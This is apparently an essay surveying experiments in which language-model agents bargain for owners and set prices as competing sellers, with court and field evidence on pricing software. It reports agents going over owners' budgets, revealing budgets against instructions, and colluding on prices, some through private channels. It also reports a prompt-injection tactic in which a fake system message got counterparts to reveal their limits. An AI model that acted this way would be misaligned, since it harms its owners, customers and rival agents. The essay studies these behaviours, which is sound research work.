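Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate simulated sales of real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had a budget and an instruction to get the lowest price it could. For each of 50 products, Zhu and colleagues tried five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

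To measure the cost of a weaker agent, they compared 39 cases in which all the pairs below had reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail | Price compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
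| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, partly because of the set-up. Two strong agents settled only 6% below the retail price, so a weak buyer that paid the full retail price would lose only that 6%, while a weak seller could lower its price as far as the wholesale cost. The averages also mostly reflect house sales, since the average payment was over $1 million.

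The 14% is a difference in prices, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) calls it lost profit. A seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage. If the chair that cost its seller 60 sells for 14% less than 80, the price drops to about 69 and the profit drops from 20 to about 9.

Selling at low prices and failing to reach deals both hurt sellers' profits. GPT-3.5 closed many sales at low margins, while GPT-4o-mini had the highest margins but closed few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced margins against sales volume and made 13 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

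These gaps seem to contradict *LLM Rationalis?*, which found that better models did not negotiate better. The studies used different tests, so the disagreement may be partly real. But skill in dividing a fixed surplus is relative. An upgraded agent gets a larger share when the other side hasn't upgraded. If both sides upgrade, there is still only 40 to share, and the average gain can rise only if fewer negotiations fail.

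### Overspending and settling early

Some agents broke their owners' limits. In one case that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent obtained a discount, as instructed, but agreed to pay $900, which was $400 over budget.

| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
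| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These rates include cases in which Zhu and colleagues set the budget too low for any acceptable deal, and no model overspent when its budget covered the retail price. Shoppers with realistic budgets would therefore see overspending less often. Even so, a rate of 3% is high for an agent with access to a bank account. A developer could prevent most overspending by using ordinary software to block any payment above the limit.

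A spending cap would not prevent overpaying when the budget is generous. Buyers with more to spend got smaller discounts, because their agents tended to accept the first price within the budget. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. Part of that difference arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price has to get a discount to buy at all. But some agents with large budgets even paid more than the retail price, which a person who sees that price on a label would rarely do. Typically, the seller's agent asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller's agent then quoted a price close to the budget.

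Others made the opposite mistake. Weak buyers with small budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they ran out of rounds.

### Taking the first proposal

In a market with many sellers, the buyer's agent also has to decide when to stop looking. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study this. Assistant agents act for synthetic customers, who might want a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has parking, and service agents act for synthetic businesses. The agents can search a catalogue, send messages, propose orders and pay.

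With ideal search results, the best models came close to maximizing the benefit to customers. Performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

This effect is different from the pull of a first offer on the final price. Suppose three sellers offer the same chair to the buyer with a limit of 100. The first asks 95, and the others reply a moment later with 80 and 70. A buyer's agent that accepts the first proposal buys from the fastest seller, however well the sellers haggle, and gains 5 for its owner when it could have gained 30.

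People often settle for the first acceptable option too, which is reasonable because comparing ten restaurants takes time and effort. If agents learned the habit from human text, they copied it without having the same reason, since they can read ten proposals in seconds. If real agents share the bias, businesses would gain more by replying faster than by improving their food. A marketplace could remove that incentive by collecting proposals for a minute and delivering them together in random order, as long as the agent didn't simply take the first one listed.

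### When agents trade real goods

Most experiments on bargaining agents use imaginary goods, but in Anthropic's Project Deal people handed over real ones. Anthropic also used the market to test whether a weaker agent would cost its owner money. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned about the difference in models, and which run would count, only after completing a survey.

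The people whom Opus represented made about two more deals each than those Haiku represented. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one run, for instance, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. In another run, Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

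Participants represented by Haiku did not seem to notice any disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

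These participants had an unusually good chance to notice, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs side by side, while a real customer would see only one. But the items each person bought and sold varied between runs, as well as the prices, and a few dollars are easy to overlook when one set of results includes a snowboard and another doesn't. An owner who asked for $40 and got $35 may also be satisfied, not knowing that someone would have paid $65.

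The experiment's participants exchanged goods only under the deals from the all-Opus run, so nobody actually lost money by having Haiku, the weaker model, as their agent. People who had lost money might examine their deals more closely. The participants were also colleagues trading with Anthropic's money and had little reason to exploit each other, so the price gaps could be wider between strangers.

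### Owners' traits in their agents' deals

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether people who use the same model get much the same deal when negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, could test them in as many simulated negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on how much the agents gained. Other participants negotiated the same sale in person, in real time.

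Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Many negotiations ended in an even split, and many others left one side with no gain.

Embeddings (numerical summaries) of the instructions explained 63% of the differences in outcomes, while participants' personal characteristics explained about 17%. The agents knew only what their owners had written, but the owners' gender and personality still helped predict the results. According to *Agentic Interactions*, some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so agents don't simply take on their owners' traits. For example, someone who is timid in person may write very firm instructions.

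Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", which may become a source of inequality alongside access to a good model. Switching to better models made little difference in their experiment, whereas in Project Deal the model mattered and the instructions apparently didn't. Owners there who told their agents to bargain aggressively were not significantly more likely to sell, and did not pay significantly less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference was due to their asking prices, which were $26 higher on average.

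Differences in how the two experiments were run could explain their different findings. Participants in the car experiment wrote and tested a detailed plan for one kind of negotiation. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people for less than ten minutes about everything they wanted to trade, and Anthropic then classified their wishes as aggressive or not. Project Deal also had only 69 participants, too few to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, aggressive instructions could have lowered a buyer's price by as much as $3 per item or raised it by as much as $4.50, a wide range when half the items cost $12 or less.

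### Does courtesy pay?

Some owners in Project Deal asked their agents to be nice because they would be trading with colleagues. The best evidence on whether this costs money comes from a much larger competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people from over 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, and ran 180,098 negotiations between the agents. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, so the two sides could increase the surplus by trading concessions. For instance, a tenant who cares most about the rent might accept a longer lease in return for a lower rent, if the landlord cares most about the length of the lease.

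GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions separately for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and firmness), so an agent could score high on both. Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points in the contracts and more money in the chair sale, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents did better. Warm agents came out ahead overall because they reached deals more often. They thanked their counterparts more, asked more questions and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal.

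Suppose a warm seller of the chair closes 90% of its negotiations at a price of 78, and a firm one closes 60% at 84. If the chair cost each of them 60, the warm seller gains 18 per sale, or 16.2 per negotiation, while the firm seller gains 24 per sale but only 14.4 per negotiation. If a seller can still sell the chair to somebody else for 70 when a negotiation fails, it gains 10 from each failure. The warm seller's average then rises to 17.2 and the firm seller's to 18.4, so firmness earns more. Warmth is most valuable to an owner who has few alternatives.

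The competition can't prove that warmth caused the better results, because the participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who asked for friendliness may have written better instructions in other ways too. A warm agent can also bargain hard. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called Therapist 2.0, which was told to build rapport above all and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on every measure. An agent told to use ruthless tactics did badly because other agents often walked away from it. This suggests that an owner should ask for a friendly tone and firm limits, and not let the agent make concessions just to be polite.

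Other successful tactics involved preparation or deception rather than manners. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote out an analysis of its role, its priorities and the point at which it should walk away before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. People receive the same advice but rarely have time to follow it so thoroughly. An agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in the text it reads. It sent its counterpart what looked like a system message, which asked for three offers from opening to final and promised that the other side would not see the answers. Many agents complied. In the chair example, a seller's agent that did so would reveal its limit of 60, and the price would end up close to 60. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its counterparts were.

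The competition's ranking took into account the other side's satisfaction, as rated by other agents. In a validation test, such ratings correlated moderately with human ones (r = 0.58). A firm that buys from the same supplier every month has good reason to care how the other side feels. In a one-off sale, an owner may prefer the extra money. The competition resembled one-off sales in that each pair negotiated without memory of earlier dealings.

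### Agents that serve each other

Satisfying the other side becomes a problem if two agents please each other at their owners' expense. In a simple sale, they can't cheat both owners through the price alone, because whatever one owner loses on the price, the other gains. Any price between 60 and 100 for the chair leaves both owners at least as well off as no sale.

Two agents can harm both owners by making a deal that should not happen. If the buyer's limit were 50 instead of 100, there would be no surplus, and at a price of 55 the seller would lose 5 and the buyer would pay 5 over the limit. Agents might make such a deal if their developers had rewarded them for completing deals, much as a commission gives an estate agent a reason to recommend a quick sale. In a contract with many clauses, two agents could also skip the work of looking for better trades. If their developer earned a fee on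 each sale, both might add extras that neither owner wanted.

Zhu and colleagues observed harmful deals. When they set the buyer's budget at 80% of the seller's cost, every sale had to break at least one owner's limit, but some agents still made sales. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost at a rate of almost 18.5% in this setting. The models that bargained worst broke limits most often, which suggests poor arithmetic and instruction-following rather than deliberate cooperation between agents, since that would probably require more skill.

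In Project Deal, one owner let her agent buy something for itself for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. The seller's agent, also a Claude model, expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". The buyer's owner had approved the purchase in advance, and there is no sign that the seller's agent gave a discount. Still, an agent that enjoys dealing with its own kind, or just writes as if it does, could plausibly make concessions for that reason. To test this, the same model would have to bargain over the same item with a counterpart it believed was a copy of itself and with one it believed was a stranger. None of these experiments was designed to make that comparison, so they leave loyalty between agents possible but unproven.

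Collusion between bargaining agents would also be hard to spot in practice. According to an article on PYMNTS, a payments news site, agents bargaining in private could reach cartel-like outcomes without leaving the public price signals that authorities can check when sellers collude. The article gives no data to support this. Owners have a similar problem, because they can't tell from the final price alone whether their agent was outmatched, gave in too early or favoured the other side. A full transcript would help with the first two, as long as somebody compared it with what other agents had achieved for the same item.

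## Experiments with language models as competing sellers

Language models that sell to the same customers can all gain from a high price, whereas in haggling one model's gain on the price is the other's loss. In most experiments, the sellers charge more than competitors would be expected to, although nobody has told them to cooperate. It is less clear that they collude in the strict sense, which requires sellers to punish anyone who undercuts. When researchers forced one seller to cut its price, only one of the nine language models they tested punished the cut. Many models seem instead to follow pricing habits that can raise prices as much as a cartel would but don't stop a rival from undercutting.

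### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. In this market, each unit costs the seller 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds. It also saw the plans and insights it had written the round before. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. Fish and colleagues told each agent its cost and discouraged very high prices, but did not say how sales depended on price or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not send each other messages.

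Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the agent's top priority and told it to explore different strategies. The "profit" version also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability. The "sales" version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each version and compared the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the profit version led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked agents with the profit version whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents consistently said yes. The hint about sales must therefore have changed what the agents focused on, rather than told them something new.

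A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking about competitors. If the shopkeeper then asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them into collusion, GPT-4 would probably answer no, as it did when Fish and colleagues asked.

Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different instructions. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and again found high prices. The agents reached these prices within a few hundred rounds and without prior training in the market, whereas Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. This removes one of the main reasons to doubt that firms would use software that learns to price this way.

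### What the agents wrote about price wars

The agents' plans contain hints about why they kept prices high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit version.

What a model writes may have little to do with why it acts, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing an agent's notes changed its prices. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. With sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Since the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, erasing the notes can't explain the effect. Both effects were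 small, less than 5% of a monopolist's markup.

Fish and colleagues don't know what in the training makes a model avoid price wars, but business writing by people is an obvious candidate. They cite a study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills overestimated how much they would gain by undercutting. A model that learned from the more skilled managers' advice would start out preferring high prices.

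### Agreements through a private channel

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents bought the same goods at a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niche each would serve. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices.

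This is explicit collusion, and it required no skill at reading signals from prices. GPT-4's private notes included the same concern about price wars, but Anthropic's agents could share it with their competitors and propose a solution.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and links it to how alike agents are when they run on the same model. But identical prices are weak evidence of collusion, because in the simplest Bertrand game competition also drives sellers with equal costs to the same price, at or just above cost. Prices well above 10 would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report how far above 10 the prices were or how many times it ran the game.

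### Sellers who differ from each other

Collusion is easiest between two copies of one model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested sellers that differed. The agents ran on an open-weight DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and competed in the same market, with ten runs for each arrangement. The researchers set each agent's patience by telling it how much to value future profits, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

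| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees less data than the other | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |

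In the pair with unequal data, one agent could not see its rival's past prices. The paper's model explains why this should weaken a cartel. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit after collusion has collapsed. If the rival notices an undercut with probability ρ and then punishes it for ever, collusion requires

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)].

In the earlier market with 60 buyers, undercutting earned 180 instead of 120, and a mild punishment left each seller with 60. To sustain collusion, the discount factor must then be at least 1/2 if the rival always notices undercutting, 2/3 if it notices half the time, and 4/5 if it notices a quarter of the time.

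The difference in model size increased the number of rounds the agents took from 195 to 458, but hardly changed the price. The smaller model followed the larger one.

The paper concludes that pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupts collusion entirely. That fits the results for the Q-learner that had stopped learning, but seems too strong for the one that kept learning. In that second case, prices never met the test for stability, but both final prices were still above the competitive level on average, the lower of the two by 8%.

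### Adding more sellers

The same paper reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages are all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, so the true premiums are larger. The next table recalculates them from the demand formula, assuming its other settings stayed the same.

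| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Premium | Monopoly price | Share of the way to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 | 26% |

Three sellers charged the full monopoly price, and four charged about the same premium over the competitive price as two did. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even their lowest final price was about 15% above the competitive level. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakens collusion, as standard theory predicts, but customers still pay noticeably more than they would under competition.

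### Four companies' models in one market

Real competitors may well buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested combinations of models in a four-seller version of the market. The sellers were the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning off or at the minimum. Their instructions were a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit version. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers used the same model. Profit gain uses the same scale as in the Q-learning simulations, where 100% is the monopoly profit.

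| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 Nano's figure was negative because its agents priced badly, not because they competed. In 14 of its 20 markets, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that many customers bought nothing. In two others, prices fell below cost. Each agent tried to stay near its rivals' prices without working out what was profitable, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

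The opening prices suggest habit rather than calculation. All 220 Claude agents opened at exactly 2.50, the middle of the permitted range, and every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00. In four of the all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00, which was higher than a cartel would have charged, and each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave. But by the demand formula, a seller that cut its price from 3.00 to 2.00 would have earned about 14 times as much in that round.

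The markets with Claude agents look much more like a successful cartel. The sellers usually settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds. Having four sellers weakened collusion between the DeepSeek agents in the previous experiment, but not between the Claude agents. Evidently, the choice of model can matter more than the number of competitors.

### The seller who raises the price earns less

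Profits in the mixed markets depended on which models were combined. The profit gain averaged 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% in the single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average of the same models' own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
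| One of each model | 2% | 40% |

Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with the highest prices, and that Gemini and Claude mostly stop adjusting theirs after about 30 rounds. A market with two Gemini sellers therefore tends to settle while prices are still high. With Claude and DeepSeek, prices start lower, and DeepSeek's early undercutting lowers them further. This explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for any single pair is weak. After correcting for the number of comparisons, no mixed pair differed significantly from the markets where its models sold only against copies of themselves. The clearest evidence that mixing models can help customers comes from the market with one seller of each model, where the average price was 1.41, compared with a competitive price of 1.33.

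GPT-5 Nano also made markets less likely to reach stable prices. Prices stabilized in 11 of the 100 runs that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept the price high but DeepSeek profited more from it. Gemini's sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 59%, while DeepSeek's charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 87%. Economists have long described the same pattern among human firms, where a price leader supports the high price and followers take its customers by charging slightly less. Normann and Sternberg's tit-for-tat seller had the same problem, because it kept offering high prices that its human rivals could undercut.

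Lee points out that a regulator would not find the firm that led prices up by looking for the one that gained most, because the leader gained least from the increase and the biggest winner was a follower that never raised its price. The ranking of these models will soon be out of date, and larger models with reasoning turned on may behave differently.

### Setting quantities instead of prices

Language models also hold back output in Cournot markets. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. When two language-model firms competed, they produced less than the Nash equilibrium quantity. Prices sometimes reached 200% of the equilibrium price (double), although the abstract says 200% *above* it (triple).

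Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents were not simply bad at the game. An agent produced competitive amounts when its rival always played the equilibrium strategy or always chose the reply most profitable for itself. The agents also chose close to the best investment levels, but their output, the decision that affects the common price, was much further from the best level. In markets with more firms, the larger firms held back output, while the small ones produced about the equilibrium amount or more.

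This makes it less likely that the agents simply misunderstood the market, but it doesn't establish that they threatened each other. Sellers who follow the trial-and-error rule from Huck and colleagues' simulations can also drift towards low output together, without understanding or punishing each other.

In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, language-model firms avoided competition in a different way. As Lee describes it, two firms could each sell two products, and each had a cost advantage in one of them. Without communicating, each firm stopped selling the product that the other could make more cheaply. Some specialisation would make sense even in a competitive market, but complete withdrawal leaves the buyers of each product with a single seller.

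Telling agents not to collude may not prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) used Lin and colleagues' market to compare an instruction not to collude with rules enforced by an outside system. According to Lee, only the enforced rules reduced collusion. In a price-setting market, however, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction not to collude. Such an instruction may work in some markets but not others, since wording changed GPT-4's prices so much.

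As a different remedy, Deshpande and Jacobson suggest requiring the largest firms to choose the most profitable reply to the current market. In their simulations, this brought prices back to the equilibrium level even though the smaller firms still used language models. To enforce this, a regulator would have to understand the market well enough to work out the most profitable reply.

### When a high price doesn't mean collusion

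All of these studies compare prices with a competitive benchmark and treat the difference as a sign of collusion, but Struski and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about this approach.

In Struski and colleagues' double auction, the competitive price was $2.00, but the last-round average was $2.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.82 for GPT-5.4. The agents were slow to close deals, so the price probably depended on which side held out longer. That is a simpler explanation than a sellers' cartel with Gemini 3.1 Pro and a buyers' cartel with GPT-5.4. Struski and colleagues conclude that a high price, or a long series of tiny price changes, is harder to interpret as collusion when the traders don't reliably reach the competitive price.

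The difference matters to a regulator because a cartel that punishes undercutting will resist a new competitor, while sellers who overcharge out of habit can lose customers to anyone who charges less.

### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether sellers punish a price cut. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, while the original continued without the cut. Any later difference in the rival's behaviour between the two markets must come from the cut or from randomness in the model. To limit the randomness, they used the same random seeds in both markets. This worked well for models they ran themselves but less well for models they reached through OpenAI's servers, so the results for the OpenAI models are noisier.

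Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts its price by about 10%, to 1.63. The rival's response is 1 if it matches the whole cut by dropping to 1.63 in the next round, and 0 if it stays at 1.81. The next table shows what the cut earns the first seller per 100 potential buyers, calculated from the demand formula, if that seller returns to 1.81 straight afterwards.

| Rival's next price | Profit in the round of the cut | Profit in the next round | Change from never cutting |
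|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 36.7 | 32.8 | +3.9 |
| 1.74 (follows 40% of the cut) | 36.7 | 28.9 | 0 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 36.7 | 23.0 | −5.9 |

The middle row shows why a seller that lowers its price after a rival's cut isn't necessarily punishing the rival. A seller that cares only about the current round will also lower its price, because its old price now loses too many customers. Tran and Yu calculate that such a seller matches between 29% and 44% of the rival's cut, so they count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than this and the rival's cut is unprofitable.

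The test worked on sellers that were known to punish. When a cheater cut its price, Q-learners trained in this market cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, and a small Qwen model instructed to punish cut its price by 1.72 times as much. The cheater lost money in both cases.

Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game without such instructions, only GPT-5.2, with Fish and colleagues' set-up, punished a price cut. Its average response was 1.01, so it matched the cut almost exactly. Friedman and colleagues' human sellers also came to match each other.

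The evidence that GPT-5.2 enforces a cartel is still weak. Tran and Yu ran only eight sessions with it, and two had a cartel-like outcome. The average price was above the monopoly level, but the profit gain was only 27%. The forced price cuts did not clearly make or lose money for the seller that made them.

### Telling habits from strategies

Tran and Yu also tested for habits by multiplying every amount of money in the market by ten. This raised the product's cost from 1 to 10 and the monopoly price from 1.92 to 19.20, so a seller who has worked out a strategy should multiply its prices by ten as well. The small Qwen model, without instructions to punish, did not. Its prices were far above the monopoly level at the original scale, at 186% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but fell to 98% at the larger scale.

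This model followed just 9% of a forced price cut, less than a seller with no interest in punishment would, and undercutting it was profitable. A researcher who saw only the second result would have mistaken this for an almost perfect cartel. The model's prices depended on which numbers appeared in the instructions. The same might be true of Lee's agents, which opened at exactly 2.50 or 3.00 every time, though Lee did not vary the scale.

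Talk of price wars doesn't distinguish the two cases either. Most of the models that wrote about price wars in Tran and Yu's experiments never started one. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek's agents mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude's in only 4%, but Claude's markets were much more profitable. Fish and colleagues found that thoughts about price wars raised GPT-4's prices, so such talk can affect what a single model does, but it is a poor guide for comparing models.

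Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices the agents actually charged. With the profit version of the instructions, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by about 1 cent on average in the next round, and by about 2 cents in total as the effect faded. With the sales version, the first-round response was only about a fifth as large. They see this as consistent with sellers rewarding and punishing each other, and the response was stronger where prices were higher. But by Tran and Yu's calculation, a seller that wasn't trying to punish its rival would have cut its price by 3 or 4 cents at once. The two studies measured responses differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, GPT-4's response looks too weak to have made undercutting unprofitable.

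Lee's markets suggest the same. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, it lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. This is why DeepSeek could charge a few cents less than its partners for the rest of the game. A seller that discovered how rarely its rivals responded could have taken more of their customers, but few agents looked for such an opportunity once prices had settled.

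High prices among language models therefore often seem to last because no seller tests them with a lower price. This leaves the prices vulnerable to a persistent undercutter like the one in Collina and colleagues' theorem. Most of the agents in these experiments did not undercut persistently, and if they learned from people to avoid price wars, other models trained on the same text may avoid them too.

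### What sellers learn from their training partners

A firm might train its pricing agent further instead of only giving it instructions. Tran and Yu did this with a very small Qwen model, rewarding it for profit, and found that the result depended on the partner it trained with.

| Partner in training | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To charge cost plus a fixed markup, close to the competitive price, and ignore its rival |
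| A seller that copies the agent's last price | To keep its price near the monopoly level, without ever punishing |
| A seller that cheats by undercutting | To match price cuts |

Each agent then played against a copy of itself. Agents that had trained with the price-copier and agents that had trained with the cheater could earn the same profits, close to a monopolist's, and a customer or regulator would see identical prices. But only the agents that had trained with the cheater punished a 10% price cut enough to make it unprofitable, and they did so in only four of nine training runs. Even in those markets, a seller could still gain from cuts of up to about 5%.

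The agents that had trained with the price-copier had learned to act as if a price cut would be punished. When two of them are paired, both keep their prices high, even though neither would retaliate if the other charged less.

A costly price war would have worked best against the cheater in the long run, but none of the trained agents learned this response. They hardly ever tried it, so training had nothing to reinforce. Q-learners try every price at random, so they did find it, though slowly. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the language model's training, it learned them, but in three of four runs it used them mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

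A language model begins training with strong expectations about how a sensible seller behaves, which limit the strategies it tries. Training may therefore leave some habits in place even when a better strategy exists. Habits produced by a reward can also outlast it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents that had learned to accept each other's unchecked work mostly kept doing so after being told that the reward had ended.

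## Field data, court cases and deployed agents

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't make a seller cut its price to see how a rival responds, so they have to work from the prices firms charged, usually without knowing how the pricing software works. Studies of petrol, online retail and rents have found signs that pricing software weakens competition when rivals also use it, although in some settings it lowered prices. The software in these studies sets or recommends prices but doesn't negotiate. Much of the published evidence on language-model agents in real use comes from a social network, where they exchange posts rather than goods.

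### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change as it happens, so that drivers can find the cheapest station. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The records don't show which stations installed the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

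Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it reacted to rivals' price changes, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to the local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes happened within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

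Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption of the software from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it, because a head office may help pay for software across the whole brand for reasons unrelated to any one station. Comparing adopters directly with other stations would be misleading, since a well-managed station might be more likely to adopt the software and also more profitable without it. Using predicted adoption, they estimated that the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and the wholesale cost, by about 15%.

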